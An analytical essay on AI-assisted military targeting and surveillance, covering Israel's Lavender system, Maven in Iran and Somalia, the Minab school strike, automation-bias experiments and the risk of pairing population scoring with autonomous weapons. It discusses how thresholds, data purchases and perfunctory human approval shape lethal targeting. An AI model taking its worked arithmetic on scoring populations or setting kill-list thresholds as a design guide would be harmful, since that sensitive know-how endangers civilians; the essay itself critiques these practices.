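To attack someone on the list, the army had to find him. Its surveillance systems linked people to their family homes, and several tracking programs alerted an officer when a marked person arrived. According to the officers, one of these programs was called "Where's Daddy?". Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses such a tool, but did not confirm its technical details.

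According to the officers, the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there. One recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Against junior militants, the army usually used unguided bombs, which could destroy the whole house. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

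Tracking adds its own errors to Lavender's. B. said a marked man often gave his phone to a son or an older brother, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Suppose 90 per cent of the people Lavender marks are militants, and the phone is with the right man 90 per cent of the time. If the two errors are independent, only 81 of 100 strikes would find a militant at home.

If each of the 100 houses also held ten other people, as in an example one officer gave, the bombs could kill those 1,000 people. A perfect classifier would barely change that number, so errors in the scores can explain only a small part of the civilian deaths the officers described. The decision to bomb junior militants in their homes matters much more. According to UN figures quoted by +972, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families.

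The army also used phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area. A separate tool divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each block. Human Rights Watch warns that this method could make an area look emptier than it was, because Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity and many people who were still there could not charge their phones.

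### The Israeli military's denial

Israel's armed forces, the IDF, rejected the central claims in a statement to the Guardian. The IDF said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the military could attack. The IDF said analysts must independently verify each target, and officers must weigh civilian harm separately for each strike.

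If this is accurate, Lavender only helped to open inquiries, and a 10 per cent error rate would be quite good for a list of people to investigate. According to the officers, however, the army used the same list to decide whom to kill.

The denial that any such system exists is hard to believe. In the 2023 presentation, the head of data science described software for "finding new terrorists" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also said that people make the final decision, which agrees with the official account. The claim about independent checks is harder to assess. The statement describes what the directives require and the officers described what they did, so they could both be true if the army ignored a strict rule for several weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully test such reports without access to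 the systems. The testimony of six officers with first-hand experience is still substantial evidence, especially since some of them defended the practice.

### Millions of recorded calls

In August 2025 the same outlets and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. The new system was meant to store "a million calls an hour".

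Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the data may have belonged to more than one military unit. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear that much. Analysts therefore have to select calls by number, place, time or an automated search, and an error in the selection changes which calls they hear.

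Three intelligence sources said that the recordings had helped to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said that the recordings had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. Recordings could also correct some of the errors described above, because a voice can reveal that a man's brother now has his phone. But an analyst with years of calls to search can find something suspicious about almost anyone. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the archive.

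None of this shows that Lavender used the recordings. Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance, and the military said Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. The military's denial soon became hard to maintain. In September, after a review by outside investigators, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data, and cut off the unit's access to some services, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

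### How much doubt a threshold accepts

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, which matters for anyone who uses scores to choose targets. But Israel has not ratified the Protocol, and governments disagree about how strictly the rule binds them. Until 2023 the Pentagon rejected any such presumption in its manual, arguing that it might "demand a degree of certainty" that war does not allow. According to Just Security, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that many states object to a strict reading, but concludes that an attacker in doubt must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack".

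So nobody reads the rule as requiring complete certainty, and no treaty gives a percentage. But some amount of doubt must be too much, and a commander who uses scores to choose targets decides how much doubt to accept when he sets the threshold. The figures in this table are invented, chosen so that the third row matches the reported size and error rate of Lavender's list.

| Threshold | People added | Share of those added who are civilians | Total marked | Civilians among all marked |
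|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 (1%) |
| 80 | 12,000 | 5% | 22,000 | 700 (3%) |
| 70 | 15,000 | 20% | 37,000 | 3,700 (10%) |
| 60 | 20,000 | 45% | 57,000 | 12,700 (22%) |

At a threshold of 70, the list as a whole is 90 per cent accurate. But one in five people with scores between 70 and 79 is a civilian, and the chance that someone who scores exactly 70 is a civilian is probably higher still. The legal question is about the particular man the army is going to bomb, so the average for the whole list is the wrong figure to use. One officer described the opposite approach, saying that even if you weren't sure the machine was right about someone, "you know that statistically it's fine."

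Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population reverses the presumption, because it treats ordinary people as possible targets on the basis of their data. That goes too far if officers use a score only to decide whom to investigate, but it is fair if a high score is enough to get someone killed, particularly when the score rises because of something ambiguous, such as a new phone. The rule requires an attacker to resolve such ambiguity in the person's favour.

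The best defence of using scores is that every other method also leaves doubt. According to Just Security, there is no inherent legal difference between a program's output and a tip from an informant, who may be lying or settling a grudge. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that the system made fewer mistakes than some soldiers would have, but nobody has published a comparison.

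Moving the threshold to meet a quota is much harder to defend. Suppose a man scores 75 on a day when the threshold is 80. The next morning the army has too few targets, so it lowers the threshold to 70. He can now be bombed at home, even though nobody has learned anything new about him.

The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Another officer argued that junior militants weren't worth the "manpower and time". But 200 analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people in less than three weeks.

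## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

An hour of an analyst's time will save a wrongly marked man only if the analyst can find out something the software didn't know. To be a real check on a machine, a reviewer needs:

- independent information, such as a recent satellite picture or an informant who knows the building
- enough time to examine it
- the competence to judge the target and to recognise how the software tends to fail
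- freedom to refuse, without a quota to meet or an impatient commander to satisfy

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little information to check the computer's answer against. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could check only that the target was a man. Having plenty of time, skill or information rarely makes up for lacking one of the others. A skilled analyst with hours to decide but only a ten-year-old photograph may still approve an attack on a barracks that has since become a school.

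### Reviewing 1,000 targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A hurried reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target and catches 10 per cent of the errors. A careful reviewer spends 30 minutes on each and catches 80 per cent. Assume for simplicity that neither rejects any correct targets.

| | 20 seconds each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 10 | 80 |
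| Wrong targets approved | 90 | 20 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| Staff hours | 5.6 | 500 |
| People needed to finish in one eight-hour shift | 1 | 63 |

Both reviews keep a human in the loop for every attack. The longer one takes about 494 more hours and prevents 70 wrong attacks. That is about seven hours of work, less than one person's working day, for each wrong attack prevented.

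These catch rates are invented, and a longer review doesn't guarantee the higher one. A reviewer who has only the data that caused the software's errors might spend all 500 hours and still catch only ten of them. Careful reviewers will also reject some correct targets. If they rejected 5 per cent of the 900, the army would lose 45 lawful attacks, and more if some targets moved during the review.

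A commander can't tell from the approval rate whether a reviewer is catching the software's mistakes. The hurried reviewer approves 99 per cent of the targets, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if the software made only ten mistakes in 1,000 proposals. To tell them apart, somebody has to plant known mistakes among the proposals in an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch.

### How often people accept wrong advice

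Experiments on automation bias have measured how readily people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

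People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them and they had no reason to switch, so they probably switched more often when it contradicted them.

The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied somewhat with people's background in AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with a middling amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. It also varied with skill, from 18 per cent for people who had got every practice round right to more than 25 per cent for those who had got every one wrong.

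But switching was often reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone guessing should probably listen to an adviser who has supposedly had "extensive testing and training". The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people defer to a machine than of how often they defer too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later measured the mistakes directly in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The paper's headline figures are lower, at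 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, apparently because they also count the rounds in which the AI was right.

The cadets were better at the task to begin with, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This is encouraging evidence for military training, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, took the test three years after the civilians, and were in no danger. Two of the three researchers also ran the earlier study, and one of them, Horowitz, wants the military to adopt autonomous weapons faster.

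Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure looks too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the paper counts 516. That count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice.

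Kahn and colleagues warn that an army's standing orders could also tell officers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, whatever their own inclinations. They think the reports that officers approved Lavender's targets within seconds were probably wrong, and that the Israeli military's use of the program reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept. The officer who described his own 20-second checks is first-hand evidence that some approvals were that quick, though he may not have been typical.

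More accurate software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose better software gets 30 of 1,000 targets wrong, but the reviewers come to trust it and catch 10 per cent of the errors. They would approve 27 wrong targets, more than the 20 that careful reviewers approved when the software made 100 mistakes.

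Neither experiment used a language model. Mistakes in a model's writing may be harder to catch than a wrong label on an aircraft because present-day AI errors are often plausible, as Kahn and colleagues point out. In March 2026 a source told CBS News that Claude's main task for the American military was sifting through and summarising intelligence reports (*How the military is using AI in war*). An officer can check the claims in such a summary but can't easily notice a report that the model left out, and the experiments didn't test that kind of error.

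### Maven and a thousand targets a day

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used a decision-support system called the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. The system puts data from drones, satellites, radars and intelligence reports on one screen and helps identify possible targets.

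Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion piece that cites Reuters. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding.

A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, but that "a human is still in the loop." At that pace, reviewing each target for half an hour would require 63 reviewers a day, and reviewing each for 20 seconds would require one. It is unclear where the actual review times fell between 20 seconds and half an hour.

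Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war in Iran, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. This suggests how few people might be involved in Iran, but the military may have assigned many more there.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 156 people, mostly children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

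The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the strike, but *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the findings as officials described them to Bloomberg. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. For years, satellite pictures had shown a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the base. Some analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody entered them in the military's main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

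A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, as Anzalone (2026) reported in *UN Report*, and found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission ruled out an accidental hit by a missile meant for the neighbouring base. Intentional targeting is compatible with what the officials told Bloomberg, because an attacker can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. The United States has not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

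There is much less evidence about AI's role. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran, and the officials' account suggests that some of them helped to process this target. But no published evidence shows whether software proposed the school, moved it up a list, or only displayed an entry that people had made years earlier. CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used Claude for the strike. The public also doesn't know who approved the target, how long the review took or which pictures the reviewer looked at.

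The original mistake was apparently a human failure to update a record. Officers using the same database without AI could have chosen the same building. AI may have mattered more because of the pace it made possible, since a slower staff would have proposed fewer targets and had longer to look at each. But the pace doesn't excuse this error, because the school had been there for years and the military could have checked the building weeks before the war.

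Human approval failed in Minab even though the information that would have prevented the attack existed. More time with the old record would not have helped the reviewer, who might have caught the mistake in five minutes with a recent satellite picture. If the officials are right, the most useful fix would have been to make sure analysts' corrections reached the people approving targets.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff most likely to raise such doubts. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a program in 2025 that had begun in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders authorise lethal force. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the civilian-harm team at Central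 Command, which runs the war, was cut from ten people to one. In an eight-hour day, one person would have 29 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Checking every target wasn't necessarily the team's job, but the figure gives an idea of how little one specialist could do.

The cuts to civilian protection staff make it harder to blame AI for civilian deaths in the war, because the cuts alone could have raised the death toll. The Pentagon then turned to AI for part of the remaining work. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

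The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI verification could work well if the software compares every record with recent satellite pictures, but it will tend to confirm mistakes in the databases if it only reads those same databases.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The Minab attack supports that warning, whatever AI's exact part in it, because an approver relying on an outdated record can't catch its errors. Approval can still be useful, since a person with current information could have stopped the attack.

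### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether Maven generally leads to more civilian deaths. Airwars, a group that records reports of civilian harm, tried to answer that question in November 2026 with older data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The counts in this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

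| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher toll per strike. With so few strikes, the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance.

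Maven may have contributed to the extra strikes, because the Pentagon built it to find more targets faster. But President Trump had loosened the near-certainty rule for Somalia earlier in 2017. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules alone could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths.

Poor intelligence was another problem. In *Death From Above*, a senior Somali security official told The Nation that "there's not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes." Software can find a truck in drone video, but it doesn't supply the local knowledge needed to identify the driver.

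The counts are also uncertain. US Africa Command denied killing civilians in some of the strikes on Airwars's list, although a spokesman told The Intercept (2020) that the command was reviewing several earlier cases in light of the group's findings. The military may have counted some dead civilians as fighters.

A much better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but the figures don't establish that it increased harm either. Readers could easily think they do from the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

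Early versions of the software were unreliable. Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny cautions that these figures may not apply to Somalia, which supplied much of the models' training video.

A case from Syria suggests that accurate detection can be dangerous too. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was focused on his compound in the village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm and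 both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who approved the attack were wrong about who was in it. Without the software, they might never have noticed him. Better detection therefore puts more people at risk unless the military also gets better at identifying them.

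### Would people do better without the software?

American forces struck the wrong buildings long before Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In 2015 an American gunship crew looking for a different building attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but nobody matched it to the building under attack in time.

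Software could plausibly have prevented both attacks. A computer can check every proposed target against a list of protected sites in seconds, even at night when staff are exhausted. It can also search new satellite pictures of thousands of old military sites for playgrounds, a task few armies have enough analysts to do by hand. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News that AI can help planners test different options and choose those likely to cause fewer casualties.

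These are good reasons to use software as a second check on targets that people propose, but weaker reasons to let it propose more targets than people can review. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." The company profits from Maven, and nobody has published a comparison showing that it reduces civilian deaths per strike.

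A lower error rate per strike could still leave more people dead. Suppose a staff without the software attacks 300 targets a day and gets 10 per cent wrong, which is 30 wrong attacks. With the software, it attacks 1,000 a day and gets 5 per cent wrong, which is 50. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign might end some wars sooner and save lives overall, but that is a claim about strategy, which a low error rate can't prove.

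An army could use some of the time it saves to review targets instead of attacking more of them. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, the army could assign 63 of the others to review 1,000 targets a day, with one person spending half an hour on each target. It would then need 83 people instead of 2,000.

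## Could surveillance scoring and autonomous weapons be joined?

More time and better records help only when the people in charge want to avoid killing the wrong person. Critics of autonomous weapons also fear a government that would use software to pick out people it dislikes and machines to kill them. There is no public evidence that any government has built such a system. The fear depends on four premises:

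1. A state can collect or buy records on nearly everyone.
2. Software can score people for whatever category the state chooses.
3. A weapon can find and hit a particular person.
4. Human approval can disappear or become a formality.

There is good evidence for parts of this, but it comes from different countries and programs. The feared system could exist only if all four premises held in one place.

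### Records on nearly everyone

SKYNET covered about 55 million phones, and Lavender reportedly drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's population. A state can also buy records from data brokers, companies that gather information from phone apps and other sources. Several branches of the American military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026) reports that European governments increasingly buy personal data too. It cites an investigation by German journalists that involved 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people.

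Records bought from brokers have gaps. They are often attached to an advertising number rather than a name, and someone without a smartphone may hardly appear in them. But a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office is easy to connect to a person, and a state can fill other gaps from its own tax, border and telephone records. "Nearly everyone" exaggerates what brokers alone can supply, but the premise is documented for a state that combines its sources.

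### Scores for any category

The clearest case of a state flagging a minority comes from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Police there used a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the program flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for internment camps. The first two premises are therefore enough for mass detention, even without autonomous weapons.

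Language models make it easier to change the category of people a surveillance system looks for. Just Security describes studies in which models inferred people's politics from writing that didn't state them, and matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles. An analyst could ask a model which people in a set of records are likely to join a protest, without first building a classifier for protesters.

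The answers may be poor. In one study cited by Just Security, five models overestimated by 20 to 60 per cent the chance that their answers were right. Software can also mistake satire for a threat, or associate Black and Muslim identities with violence, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

However, critics are much easier to find than couriers, who hide. Critics often post under their own names, and there are usually far more of them. Suppose that 5 per cent of a population oppose the government, and a program finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. That false positive rate is more than 600 times the lowest one on the NSA's slides, yet about 46 per cent of the people flagged would be opponents. Members of a minority can be even easier to find, since some states already record religion or ethnicity. States do flag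 people this way, but there is only partial evidence that they could reliably score people for any category a ruler might name.

### A weapon that finds one person

Crews operating American drones have watched and killed many specific people. The killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 was more automated. A machine gun mounted on a truck shot him but left his wife, who was with him, unhurt. Iranian officials said the gun had recognised his face. The New York Times reported in 2021 that a human operator had fired it remotely over a satellite link, with software correcting for the delay.

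The drones in Ukraine that reportedly search without an operator look for types of target, such as trucks or soldiers. Recognising a particular man is harder, because he may cover his face, stay indoors or lend his phone to his brother. Surveillance scoring and weapons have been combined with an operator involved, but there is no well-documented case of a weapon that searched for a particular person, recognised him and killed him without an operator.

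But a state that accepts the deaths of bystanders doesn't need that much precision. According to the officers who described Lavender, the Israeli military bombed people on its list in their homes. A weapon can do that without recognising a face, as long as it hits the right house at the right time.

### Approval as a formality

One officer said he took 20 seconds to approve a target from Lavender's list, and approval that quick is close to a formality. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made this point in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, saying that such a list has "automated, essentially, the targeting element" even if a person approves the strikes.

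Rules on human control can also require little of it. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* quotes contract language that bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a person to approve each attack.

Commanders have their own reasons to keep a person involved, because a machine that picks the wrong target can waste a missile or kill their own troops. A dictator has more to fear, because the software might flag one of his generals. According to first-hand testimony, human approval has become perfunctory, but a weapon that hunts individuals without any human approval is hypothetical.

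### Error and abuse

Such a system could kill people by mistake, such as a teacher it wrongly scores as a militant. It could also work as its owner intends and kill people it has correctly identified as critics of the government or members of a minority. More accurate scoring would make the mistakes rarer, but it would also help such an owner find more of the people they want to kill.

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 20,000 publicly criticise the government.

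| | Poor software | Better software | Very good software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of critics found | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Critics flagged | 10,000 | 18,000 | 19,800 |
| Other people flagged | 99,800 | 9,980 | 998 |
| Precision | 9% | 64% | 95% |

If the government kills everyone the program flags, nearly twice as many critics die with very good software as with poor software. Almost 99,000 fewer other people die, so the total number of deaths is much lower. The very good software may still be more dangerous, because a ruler can use it to kill his critics at far less risk to himself. Many rulers would never use the poor software, since killing 100,000 people who had done nothing, including their own supporters, might start a revolt.

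The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gives a reason for this in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). When a government kills indiscriminately, obeying it offers no safety, so people have less reason to obey. Accurate scores would restore that reason, because anyone who kept quiet could expect to live. But Jason Lyall found in 2009 that Chechen villages which Russian forces had shelled more or less at random saw fewer insurgent attacks afterwards than similar villages that had not been shelled.

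Some rulers won't care about false alarms, or will welcome the fear they cause. The base-rate arithmetic won't deter a ruler who is content to kill everyone on the list, though it is a good argument to put to an agency that wants to catch terrorists, since false alarms waste its time.

Most safeguards against error do not prevent abuse. A weapon that reliably kills the intended people would pass a reliability test even if those people were not legitimate targets, and an officer who checked every name would make the killing more accurate. Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance does not depend on how often the software is wrong, unlike its reliability argument against autonomous weapons.

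Accurate records could endanger people long before computers. The Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register that listed people's religion. During the German occupation, about three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, but the register made Jews easier to find. In 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry to destroy its cards.

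### *Slaughterbots*

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) depicts a world in which all four premises hold. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The weapon in the film is a tiny drone that recognises a person's face, flies up to their head and sets off an explosive. A salesman boasts that a swarm could kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers then use the drones on politicians and student activists. *Killer Robots Are Here*, from an AI newsletter, treats the film as a warning about crackdowns on political opponents, journalists and dissidents.

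Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He accepted that the technology existed and attacked the story around it. In the passage Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he lists four assumptions:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
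- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful".

Russell and three colleagues replied that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", according to an extract in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). Weapons are scalable in this sense if a small group can kill more people by buying more of them, without recruiting anyone to operate them. They also argued that an arms race would shift power from states to groups that treaties and trade barely constrain. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that people can disagree about how the same technology will shape the future. He also noted that several non-state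 groups had launched saturation attacks with drones in the previous few weeks, which made his fourth assumption look less fanciful.

The war in Ukraine has since shown that countries can make small attack drones in enormous numbers, though pilots fly most of them. It has also produced jammers, nets and interceptor drones, so Scharre was right to expect defences.

His objections are mostly about terrorists and are weaker if the attacker is a government. A government doesn't have to steal the weapons or prepare the attack in secret, and its critics are unlikely to own jammers. But a government that controls its own streets can send the police instead, who can take a critic alive and make him name his friends. Drones would add little unless the critics lived abroad, there were too few police, or the police might refuse.

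### Soldiers who might refuse

In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted Alpha, an elite security unit, to storm the Russian parliament building. Alpha refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that machines would remove this check. A ruler who wants to kill thousands of his own citizens now needs many people to do it, any of whom might refuse, but a drone will attack whoever its software selects.

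Soldiers' refusal has never been a dependable protection, because most governments that have ordered massacres have found enough people to carry them out. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

Surveillance also used to need many people. During the Vietnam War, a US Army program employed about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. At that rate, the Army would have needed 1.5 million agents to keep files on 100 million people. Software could do much of this work with a tiny fraction of the staff, so automating both surveillance and shooting would remove many of the people who might refuse to take part.

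An automated force still needs engineers, maintainers and commanders, who can also refuse to take part, but some of them are less able to prevent abuse by refusing. Engineers may have finished their work years earlier, believing they were building a defence against invaders. To prevent the later abuse, they would have had to reject a weapon with a legitimate purpose. If they do object, another company may take over the work, as Palantir did when it replaced Google on Project Maven. A maintainer can charge the batteries without knowing who is on the target list.

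The reply is strongest on commanders, because somebody still has to choose the category and order the attack, and Xu was a commander. But a ruler can select, pay and watch a hundred loyal people more easily than a hundred thousand, and none of the hundred has to look at a crowd before deciding. On the other hand, each of them has more power than a soldier does, because ten technicians might be able to disable the whole system, while ten soldiers who refuse can seldom stop an army.

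Autonomous weapons could greatly reduce a ruler's need for human cooperation, but would not remove it. Nobody can measure how much this would raise the risk, because no ruler is known to have used them this way. The reduced need for cooperation would matter most where a ruler has loyal commanders but doubts his ordinary soldiers.

### What American agencies may buy and analyse

A state needs records to score people, so limits on data apply before there is a weapon that someone could refuse to operate. American law sets fairly strict limits on the government demanding location data but much looser ones on buying it.

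The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling on 29 June 2026 that acquiring even a short stretch of someone's location history is a search. After a robbery in Virginia, police had obtained data from Google on the phones within 150 metres of a credit union during a single hour. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the police's warrant was valid, as the digital-rights group EFF explains.

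Agencies maintain that they need a warrant only for records they compel a company to produce, so they can still buy similar data from a broker. Courts have not settled whether they can do so after *Chatrie*, and Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, answers "Maybe". If people keep a right to privacy in their movements after sharing them with Google, it is hard to see why a payment to a broker should end that right. The government can reply that the broker sold the data voluntarily.

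Part of the gap comes from a 1986 privacy law. It bars some companies from selling customer data to the government, but it doesn't cover data brokers, which barely existed then. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out, a company covered by the law can sell the data to a broker, who can sell it to the government.

US government agencies buy commercial location data. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in 2026 that the bureau was buying Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. A government report described by CBS News warned that such data can reveal people's private behaviour and social connections. The report, quoted by Chin (2023), also calls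 today's commercial data "less possible to avoid" than older kinds of public information.

The Constitution limits the government more than it limits companies because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people or put them on a watch list. That difference weakens the reasonable defence that it would be strange to bar only American agencies from buying these records when anyone else can, including foreign governments.

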